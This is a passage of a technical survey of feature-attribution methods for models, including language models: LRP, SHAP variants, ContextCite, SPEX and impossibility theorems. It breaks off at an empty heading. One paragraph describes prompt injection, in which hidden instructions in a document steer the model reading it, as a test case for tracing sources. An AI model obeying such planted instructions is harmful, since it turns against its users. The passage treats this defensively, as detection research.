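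Transformers also need information about word order, which earlier versions of LRP ignored. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds rules that assign credit to each token's position as well as its content. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, this improved on AttnLRP by about 3% on one perturbation measure and 8% on another. For next-word prediction, the gains were 0.5% and 3%. Scores for position alone did roughly as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that AttnLRP misses part of the computation. Results on images were mixed, and the new method did worse than AttnLRP in half the comparisons that perturbed the most relevant patches first.

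In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that some earlier comparisons kept more words for methods whose scores were higher on average, which could make those methods look better. After they corrected for this, their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed the important words. No method consistently did best when the test kept only the important words.

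The most realistic trial so far is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applied AttnLRP to real benchmark failures. The researchers collected 926 wrong answers from small open models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. They tried to identify which input tokens led the model to prefer its first wrong token to one that would have corrected the answer. Only about a fifth of the failures had a clear pair of tokens to compare, and the scores were informative for only some of those. The method did handle agent transcripts averaging more than 12,000 tokens, far longer than the inputs in most earlier studies.

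LRP is also difficult to use in practice because someone has to write rules for each new type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes applying the rules to the basic operations that training software records automatically, so the same code can handle different types.

### Cost and access

| Method | Access needed | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
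| SmoothGrad | weights | one forward and one backward pass per noisy copy, often 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | weights | one forward and one backward pass per step, usually 20 to 300 |
| DeepLIFT | weights and a rule for each type of layer | two forward passes and one backward |
| LRP, AttnLRP | weights and a rule for each type of layer | one forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | weights of a convolutional network | one forward pass and part of a backward pass |
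| Deleting each feature once | outputs only | one forward pass per feature, plus one for the original |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | outputs only | one forward pass per altered copy, often thousands |

The difference grows with the length of the input. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, deleting each token once takes about 1,000 forward passes, while AttnLRP still needs one forward and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their language-model tests because it would have required too much computation.

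Query-based methods need less memory, however. A backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which the computer must store or recalculate. Achtibat and colleagues could use perturbation to explain a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of input on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors. LRP ran out of memory on the same machine, even when it recalculated many of the intermediate results.

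An outside assessor who can only query a model has to use LIME, SHAP or deletion. An assessor who has the weights can first use a gradient-based method to pick out a few suspicious tokens from a long input, then change those tokens to see whether the output depends on them.

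## Attribution for language models

Attribution methods explain a number, such as the score a classifier returns. A language model that answers in free text returns a string of tokens, so the assessor has to choose a number to derive from it. The assessor also has to choose which parts of the prompt to score and what to replace a removed part with.

### One prompt, several questions

Suppose the prompt is "The clinic opens at 8. It closes at 5. Parking is free. When does the clinic close?" and the model answers "The clinic closes at 5." There are at least four possible targets:

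| Target | What the scores explain |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of "5" after "The clinic closes at" | why the model gave this time |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | why the model gave this answer in these words |
| Similarity of new answers to the original | what keeps the answer's wording the same |
| A judged property, such as a grade for politeness | why the answer was polite |

The question gets a large score if the target is the whole answer, because removing it would make the words "The clinic closes at" unlikely. It may get a small score if the target is only "5", because those words are then already part of the input.

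Similarity can stay high when the part of an answer that matters changes. If the original answer is "The clinic closes at 5" and an altered prompt produces "The clinic closes at 7", four of the five words match, and the cosine similarity of the word counts is 0.8. The correct answer "It shuts at 5" has a similarity of only 0.45. A judged property avoids this problem, but the grader's mistakes then affect the scores. Both targets also require the model to generate a new answer, token by token, for every altered prompt. To get the log-probability of an existing answer, the model only has to process the text once for each prompt.

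The choice of unit affects how much computation is needed and how detailed the scores are. The prompt's 17 words form 131,072 subsets, while its four sentences form only 16. A score for "It closes at 5" is easy to read but does not show which word mattered. Scoring single words gives more detail, but deleting "5" leaves a broken sentence that the model would rarely receive in use.

The choice of replacement matters because a model can often give the same answer without the deleted text. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt, and 0.5 without the sentence stating the clinic's closing time, because many clinics close at 5. Deleting the sentence tests whether the model needs it to give this answer, and lowers the log-probability by 0.6. Changing the sentence to "It closes at 7" tests whether the answer follows the sentence, and might lower the probability of "5"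 to 0.02, a drop of 3.8 in log-probability.

A third option is to use neutral wording as the baseline. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains the output of FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT gave 0.94 to a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. The baseline sentence removed "strong", replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and "quarter" with "year", and scored −0.04. "Strong" received 0.95 of the 0.98 difference. These attributions measure tone relative to a bland company announcement, and a different baseline could change them.

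### Shapley sampling over parts of a prompt

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapt Shapley values to prompts, using similarity as the target. Their method needs only the model's answers:

1. Send the full prompt and keep the answer.
2. Delete each token in turn and collect a new answer each time.
3. Collect answers for a random sample of other combinations, with several tokens missing.
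4. Compare each new answer with the original, using word counts that give rare words more weight (TF-IDF).
5. For each token, take the average similarity over the combinations that include it and subtract the average over those that do not.
6. Rescale the scores so that they are comparable between prompts.

When computed over all combinations, the difference in step 5 equals the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives every subset of the other tokens the same weight.

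If the user skips step 3 to save money, the scores come from single deletions alone. In the three-word spam example, with the filter's score as the target, "free" would get 15, "winner" 30 and "hello" −45 before rescaling. The words rank in the same order as under plain deletion, but the scores always add up to zero, so an irrelevant word gets a large negative score. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that random combinations improved the estimates' accuracy only when the sample covered about 40% of all combinations. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the model would have to generate about 420,000 answers.

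Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the original words scored higher than the inserted ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so noise or the rescaling probably accounts for part of TokenSHAP's gap too.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which reduces computation by scoring sections of the prompt instead of individual tokens. It has three replaceable components. A splitter divides the prompt into meaningful sections, such as the task description and each requirement. A modifier deletes sections, and a comparator measures how much the output changes. For generated code, the comparator considers syntax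 and data flow as well as matching words. A prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight sections, which form 256 subsets.

Scores for sections are also easier to act on. If a requirement scores near zero, the model either ignored it or would have met it anyway, and a developer can check the code to find out which.

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on four models by inserting nonsense sentences about as long as the real sections into prompts. They kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed exactly the same, and FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense very low scores. However, this test is easy to pass. Deleting the nonsense restores the original prompt, which is known to give the same output, so the similarity between the outputs stays at its maximum. Any method that ranks sections by single deletions must therefore put the nonsense last or tied for last. Vitale and colleagues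 report using no random combinations, a setting that reduces TokenSHAP to single deletions, although they also limited prompts to 12 sections so that they could compute exact Shapley values.

### Tracing a statement to its context

Many language-model applications add documents to the prompt, and an assessor may want to know which sentence led to a particular claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this with a sparse linear surrogate, much like LIME's. The method removes a random half of the context sentences on average and computes the probability *p* that the model would still produce the original statement. It repeats this for a few dozen random selections and converts each probability to a logit:

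$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The linear surrogate model predicts logits instead of probabilities because its outputs are unbounded, as logits are, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Lasso then fits the sentence weights. This needs few queries because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence once would have taken 98. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure for single tokens.

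Random removal also works when sentences repeat the same information. Suppose the clinic's notice also includes "Doors lock at 5", and the logit of the answer is 2 if either sentence is present and −2 if both are missing. Deleting only one sentence leaves the logit at 2, so both score zero. In the random selections, the other sentence is missing half the time, so both get a weight of about 2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the statement's log-probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat deleting one sentence at a time, gradients, attention weights and semantic similarity. Both measures rely on deletion, as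 ContextCite does, so they do not test whether deletion was the right intervention.

ContextCite's scores show which sentences led the model to make a statement, but those sentences may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should still point to that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check statements by giving the model only the top-ranked sentences and asking it whether its statement was correct. The model's replies distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones better than when it had the whole context.

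ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. It ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten attacks and attacks found by optimisation. An assessor could use this to find the source of a bad answer, but only after someone notices that the answer is bad.

### Searching for interactions

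A linear surrogate cannot represent how words change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive without the other. Interaction scores could reveal this, but earlier methods for computing them had to check every possible group of words and became impractical above about 20 features.

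SPEX represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words *T*:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here *S* is the set of masked words and *F*(*T*) is the strength of group *T*. A group's term changes sign each time another of its words is masked. Suppose a review scores +1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 if only one is masked. A single term for the pair reproduces these scores exactly, while each word's Shapley value is zero.

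A prompt of 100 words has too many groups of words to test one by one, so SPEX relies on most strengths being close to zero. It chooses the masks so that the strengths add up in a few hundred batches, most of which should contain at most one large value. It then flips the same selection of words in every mask and queries the model again. Each large value changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of words from its group. After several such selections, the pattern of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code allows for some wrong signs.

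SPEX handled inputs with about 1,000 features and predicted a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods. For one question with 128 context sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini on their version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. An assessor could test that explanation by replacing "trolley" with another vehicle.

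The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by dropping one word from an important group were also important. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs for random masks, extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the strongest. About 200 interactions were enough in two of the tests.

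Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than lasso. It cut time about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for an image-and-text model, which were smaller reductions than in queries. The trees might also miss a pair like the idealised "never fails", because neither word has an effect on average, so splitting on either one first would not improve a tree's predictions.

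Butler and colleagues note that SHAP's *R*² was below zero in the earlier SPEX tests, so its scores predicted outputs for masked prompts worse than a constant would. This is partly because the tests mask about half the words at random, whereas Kernel SHAP gives most weight to prompts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. An assessor who wants to know how small changes to a real prompt affect the output should test the scores on such changes.

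*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends Witter and colleagues' tree-based estimator from single features to interactions. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, includes an optional correction for the trees' errors, and it had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy as the number of features and the size of the interacting groups grow, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. For a prompt with hundreds of tokens, the user would normally get the trees' interactions without the correction, and these may differ from the language model's.

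An outside assessment, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), rates SPEX as easy to transfer to new models but notes that its developers tested it on only a few datasets. The assessment also finds that SPEX can help detect faulty reasoning but has not produced hypotheses about how to improve that reasoning.

### Models behind an interface

ContextCite and SPEX need probabilities or raw scores, but some commercial interfaces return only text. The same prompt can also produce different answers by chance, so comparing single answers from before and after a change can mislead.

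*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures a token's importance by comparing collections of answers. The method replaces the token with one of its nearest neighbours, a token that a separate embedding model represents by a similar list of numbers. It then samples many answers to the original and altered prompts and measures how similar the answers are in meaning. The token matters if answers to the two prompts differ more from each other than answers to the same prompt do. In one of the paper's examples, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

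The clinic example would take 1,040 answers with three neighbours per word and 20 answers per prompt. If each of the 17 words were tested once at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear to matter by chance. Rauba and colleagues support the method with illustrative examples and checks of its settings, but did not compare it with other methods on a benchmark. The method also measures the effect of small substitutions, so a word can score low if its neighbours mean nearly the same thing.

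If log-probabilities are available, the assessor can average over every possible replacement. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a token as

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

The denominator averages the answer's probability over every token in the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. This resembles conditional filling in tables and has the same side effect of giving a token a score of zero when the other words make it certain, even if the model relies on it.

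| Method | Usual unit | Queries | What the interface must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | token | at least one new answer per token | text |
| FeatureSHAP | prompt section | at least one new answer per section | text |
| ContextCite | sentence | 32 to 256 | probability of a given answer |
| SPEX | word or sentence | about 20,000 for 100 features | probability or raw score |
| ProxySPEX | word or sentence | about a tenth as many as SPEX | probability or raw score |
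| Comparing collections of answers | token | neighbours × samples for each token | text |

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are an alternative that takes almost no effort to read, but researchers have disagreed about whether they explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could give similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation, as Shilpika and colleagues recount.

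Later results suggest that attention works for some models and not for others. In the ContextCite tests, average attention performed nearly as well as the surrogate on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found that attention in a small sentiment model often highlighted punctuation and the start-of-text marker instead of words such as "wonderful". That comparison judged explanations partly by whether they matched human intuition, so it is weak evidence about faithfulness. An assessor who wants to use attention can compare it with the effects of deleting parts of the prompt, using a sample of prompts on the model under review.

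### Scores and the model's own stated reasons

A language model can also produce an explanation when asked for one. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with SHAP scores on financial tables. They gave four open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) the names and values of a row's features and asked for a probability. The three tasks were to predict company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial workers' licences.

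They explained 250 rows per dataset, using four random orders and five background points. For a table with 21 features, the number of model calls is about

$$250 \times 4 \times (21+1) \times 5 = 110{,}000$$

for each pair of dataset and model, or 1.32 million for all twelve pairs.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect. They correlated each feature's values with its SHAP scores to get the corresponding answer from SHAP. Random guessing would match that answer a third of the time.

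| Model | Agreement | Agreement when the model also gave a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Disagreements occurred even for the three most important features. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations are based on the usual associations of a feature's name. For example, "profit" sounds positive whatever the prediction task. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to test this.

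The low agreement is good grounds for not treating a model's stated reason as a record of how it reached its answer. But the models gave their reasons for a feature in general, without being given a row or their own prediction, so the study did not test explanations of individual decisions. The SHAP scores are also uncertain, because they come from only four feature orders and a background of cluster averages. The models also predicted poorly, with two of the four ranking cases worse than chance on the licence task, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to explain. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

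### SHAP on a model's internal features

Attribution can also start from a language model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often assign a feature a meaning, such as "praise", by reading the texts that activate it.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP finds the internal features that affect a model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then switched off or strengthened features inside GPT-2 and measured how much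 this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

Across 116 features, larger SHAP scores were only weakly associated with larger effects (rank correlation 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network). SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effect with either probe, although the linear probe's own weights did (correlation 0.41). For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other much better (correlations 0.42 to 0.80). Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have identified what drives the model.

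The researchers also edited 100 sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the scores did not reflect a change that affected the model.

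Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes, while their interventions measured effects on GPT-2 itself. A probe can use a feature that the later layers of GPT-2 ignore, so some of the disagreement may come from the probe and not from SHAP. They tested only one model, layer and task, but their method of checking the scores by intervention would work equally well on others.

### Reasoning, tools and long contexts

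Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Suppose a model reads a clinic's notice and writes "The notice gives a closing time of 5. So the clinic closes at 5." ContextCite explains the second sentence while keeping the first in place. Deleting the closing time from the notice then has little effect because the first sentence still contains it, so the notice scores near zero even though the answer came from it.

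One solution is to work backwards, attributing the answer to the reasoning and then the important reasoning steps to the prompt. Another is to let the model write new reasoning for each altered prompt and compare the final answers. This captures the prompt's indirect effects, but it takes far more computation and brings back the problem of random variation. If the interface hides the reasoning, only the second method can be used. Neither method shows whether the written reasoning faithfully describes how the network computed its answer.

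The assessor faces a similar choice when the model uses tools. If the model looks up the clinic's hours on the web, the answer depends on the page the search returns, which isn't in the user's prompt. The assessor can keep the search results fixed and score them as context, which shows what in the record led to the answer. Or the assessor can alter the request and run the whole system again, which also captures changes in what the model searches for. For repeated runs, the assessor needs saved copies of the pages, since a website may change between runs. If the tools can send messages or make payments, the assessor also needs a safe test environment.

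Longer contexts make each query take more compute and increase the number of parts to score. For 50 documents of 100 sentences each, deleting each sentence in turn takes 5,000 queries. Deleting each document in turn, and then only the sentences in the top three, takes 350 queries. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests this kind of shortcut, as well as replacing the large model with a smaller stand-in, and finds that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. Starting with whole documents can also miss a fact that appears in two of them.

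When an assessor deletes one sentence of the context at a time, every sentence can score near zero, either because the model learned the fact in training and doesn't need the context, or because the context repeats the fact many times. Deleting the whole context distinguishes the two cases. The answer stays likely if the model learned the fact in training, and becomes much less likely if the fact came only from the context.

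## What can and cannot be inferred from an attribution score

An important feature can score zero even when nothing in the prompt is repeated. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model with two unrelated features in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that can change the prediction.

### A zero for the feature that decides

Both features are either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

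| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When *x*₁ is 1, the output is 1 for either value of *x*₂, so changing this prediction requires changing *x*₁. The average output is 0.75 over all four inputs, 1 over the two with *x*₁ = 1, and 1.25 over the two with *x*₂ = 1.

| Order | Credit for *x*₁ | Credit for *x*₂ |
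|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Revealing *x*₁ raises the average output if *x*₂ is unknown and lowers it by the same amount if *x*₂ is known to be 1, so the two effects cancel. Correlation does not cause the cancellation, because the features are independent and so marginal and conditional filling give the same scores.

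SHAP averages the scores from four baselines, and this cancels out the effect of *x*₁. Compared with (0, 0), *x*₁ scores 0.5 and *x*₂ scores 1. Compared with (0, 1), *x*₁ scores −0.5 and *x*₂ scores 0. The other two baselines give zeros for both features. The average for *x*₁ is therefore 0, but an assessor who looked at the scores for each baseline separately would find that *x*₁ matters.

The example is one of a family. If the first two outputs are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, for any number α, *x*₁ still scores zero and *x*₂ scores α, so the unneeded feature's score can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same researchers, constructs smooth models with the same fault, so the fault does not depend on features that take only the values 0 and 1. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

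Létoffé and colleagues call the scores misleading. By their definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here that set contains only *x*₁, so they would expect *x*₁ to get all the credit.

One can also defend the scores as correct measures of something else, which is how far revealing a feature moves the average output. For *x*₁, these movements average to zero. The score for *x*₂ also has a basis, since *x*₂ changes the output by 2 whenever *x*₁ is 0. But this defence is little help to an assessor who wanted to know what could change the prediction. Whether or not one accepts it, a SHAP score of zero is no evidence that the model ignores a feature.

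### Scores built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep Shapley's rule. Their corrected scores replace the average output with a yes-or-no test:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the same prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, fixing *x*₁ guarantees an output of 1 and fixing *x*₂ does not. Revealing *x*₁ therefore raises the value from 0 to 1 in both orders, and the corrected scores are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. In general, a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in the researchers' sense. The correction also helps with the filter that flags messages containing exactly one of two words. SHAP gives both words a score of zero. Guaranteeing the filter's output requires fixing both words, so each gets a corrected score of 0.5.

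The corrected scores don't show how much each feature changes the output. In the original spam message, both "free" and "winner" are needed to guarantee exactly 60 points, so each gets 0.5, even though "winner" adds more points. When the output is a number, the user also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

The scores are also harder to compute, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible input. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them exactly is NP-hard even for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute, which means that a fast general method probably does not exist. For complex models, their program, nuSHAP, avoids this difficulty by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so an input outside the sample could still violate it.

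*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the team's later overview, compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. The measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was below 0.5 on eight of the datasets and zero on images of handwritten digits, though it reached 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. The overview concludes that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. Disagreement shows only that the two scores measure different things, not which is more useful.

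An assessor can try a correction that takes less computation and works with existing software. It replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction under review and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary SHAP. In the two-feature example, *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues tested the idea on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them. Ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of those inputs, and the modified version did so for none. However, earlier work had found the same kind of fault in models with yes-or-no outputs, so the correction is not guaranteed to work.

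### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

The two-feature model was built to make SHAP fail, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader result about any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature in a model that adds up separate functions of single features gets the score that its own function would get.

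An assessor's question can be treated as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near one input. For a rejected borrower, the hypotheses might be that a slightly better credit rating would raise the approval score, and that it would not. The assessor uses a rule to choose between them based on the attribution scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the effect when the effect exists, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no effect when there is none. Both are defined as the lowest values across all the models the assessor considers possible.

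Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

This is because attribution scores depend on the model's outputs far from the input as well as near it. Suppose a lender puts applicants into five credit bands of equal size, and our applicant is in band 3. The table shows the approval scores that four possible models give each band.

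| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Attribution for band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| D | 15 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 15 | 10 |

Moving up one band helps the applicant under models A and D, hurts them under B and makes no difference under C. Every model gives band 3 a score of 50 and has an average score of 40, so by completeness the attribution is 10 in all four. By linearity, the same is true of larger models that add one of these functions to functions of other features.

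The general proof follows the same steps. For any two behaviours near the input, we can build one model with each and adjust their outputs far from the input until both models have the same attributions. A rule that uses only the attributions must answer "yes" with the same probability, *p*, for both models. Its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*, so their sum is at most 1.

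This argument relies on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain these adjusted versions, which is easily true of neural networks. Second, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood the question is about. If all the baseline applicants came from bands 2 to 4, the outputs for bands 1 and 5 could not compensate for changes elsewhere.

This theorem rules out a guarantee that holds across a whole class of models, but it does not imply that SHAP performs at chance on every model in the class. A rule could work well on most networks that people train and still fail on a few. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on questions about recourse and spurious features. The failure therefore also occurs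 in models that were not specially constructed, although an assessor cannot infer from eight datasets how likely it is on another.

### Where scores do carry information

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its outputs far from an input can't offset its outputs nearby. With marginal filling, a reader can recover that slope by dividing a feature's SHAP score by the feature's difference from its average. Suppose an applicant earns 10,000 less than average and income has a score of −20. With income measured in thousands, dividing −20 by −10 gives a slope of 2, so each extra 1,000 of income raises the output by 2 points. A reader who took the negative score to mean that higher income lowers the output would be wrong.

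Very small changes are another exception. In a smooth model, the sign of the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output will rise or fall for a small enough change in a feature. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient because it is not complete. But the borrower probably wants to know about a change of a whole credit band, over which the slope could reverse. Gradients don't help with decision trees, because their outputs are flat almost everywhere and jump at the thresholds.

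*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a reader must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model could behave. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative for functions with small gradients and little curvature. An assessor who has the developer's records of tree depth can therefore learn more from the same scores than one who has only a black box. Even informative scores can give zero to the feature that decides the output, as SHAP does in the two-feature example, where the model is a tree of depth two.

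Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Here, the assessor would change the borrower's credit band, keep everything else fixed and record the output. Querying bands 2 and 4 is enough to distinguish all four models in the table.

Continuous features need more queries, because an effect may appear in only part of the range. If the output changes noticeably on 1% of the range, 459 random queries have a 99% chance of finding at least one such point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for direct querying that takes about 20,000 evaluations in their example. The SHAP scores for the ten-feature credit model took about five times as many, or 100,000 evaluations per prediction.

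Like other direct tests, querying the model works only for features the assessor already suspects. Attribution scores can suggest more features to test, as long as the assessor does not take a low score as ruling a feature out.

### Advice that has to jump

A rejected applicant may want to know how to change the outcome, rather than get an answer about one feature. People also tend to expect such advice to be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always meet both demands.

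A list of attribution scores can be read as a direction of change, showing which features to raise and which to lower. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get a good enough result through a change within their reach, the scores point towards such a change. It is robust if the scores vary continuously with the input. For almost any definition of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

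A model with the output *x*² shows why. Suppose each person can move *x* by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Anyone below −0.25 has to move left, anyone above 0.25 has to move right, and people in between can go either way. If the attribution's sign tells people which way to move, it must be negative on one side of this middle region and positive on the other. An attribution that varies continuously therefore has to pass through zero somewhere inside the region. A person at that point gets no advice, although moving by 1 in either direction would raise the output enough.

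SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it has to fail on recourse. For *x*², its score is 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0 and so gives no direction in which to change *x*. Integrated Gradients can give the wrong direction. For the bell-shaped model *e*^(−*x*²) with a baseline of 0, its score at *x* = 2 is −0.98. Someone who wants to lower the output could read the negative sign as a reason to reduce *x*, but reducing *x* by one would raise the output from 0.02 to 0.37, while increasing it by one would lower the output almost to zero.

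Part of this failure comes from reading the score's sign as the direction in which to change the feature. Integrated Gradients defines −0.98 as the change in output from the baseline, which doesn't imply that anyone should reduce *x*. However, the impossibility proof doesn't depend on how a method computes its scores, and it also covers methods designed to recommend changes.

Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that were no help in getting it accepted, although darkening the background would have been enough.

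For some models, an attribution can both give useful advice and vary continuously with the input. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, which has no dents or holes, every rejected input has a single nearest accepted input, and the difference between them can serve as the attribution. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it. Another option is to list every direction that would help instead of choosing one.

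When the two demands conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. An assessor should therefore be careful about failing a method because its scores jump between similar people. A jump can come from sampling noise, which is a defect, or from a real change in which option is best. The assessor can tell these apart by repeating the explanation for each person, since noise changes the scores even when the input stays the same.

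### Whether a score can show that a decision is wrong

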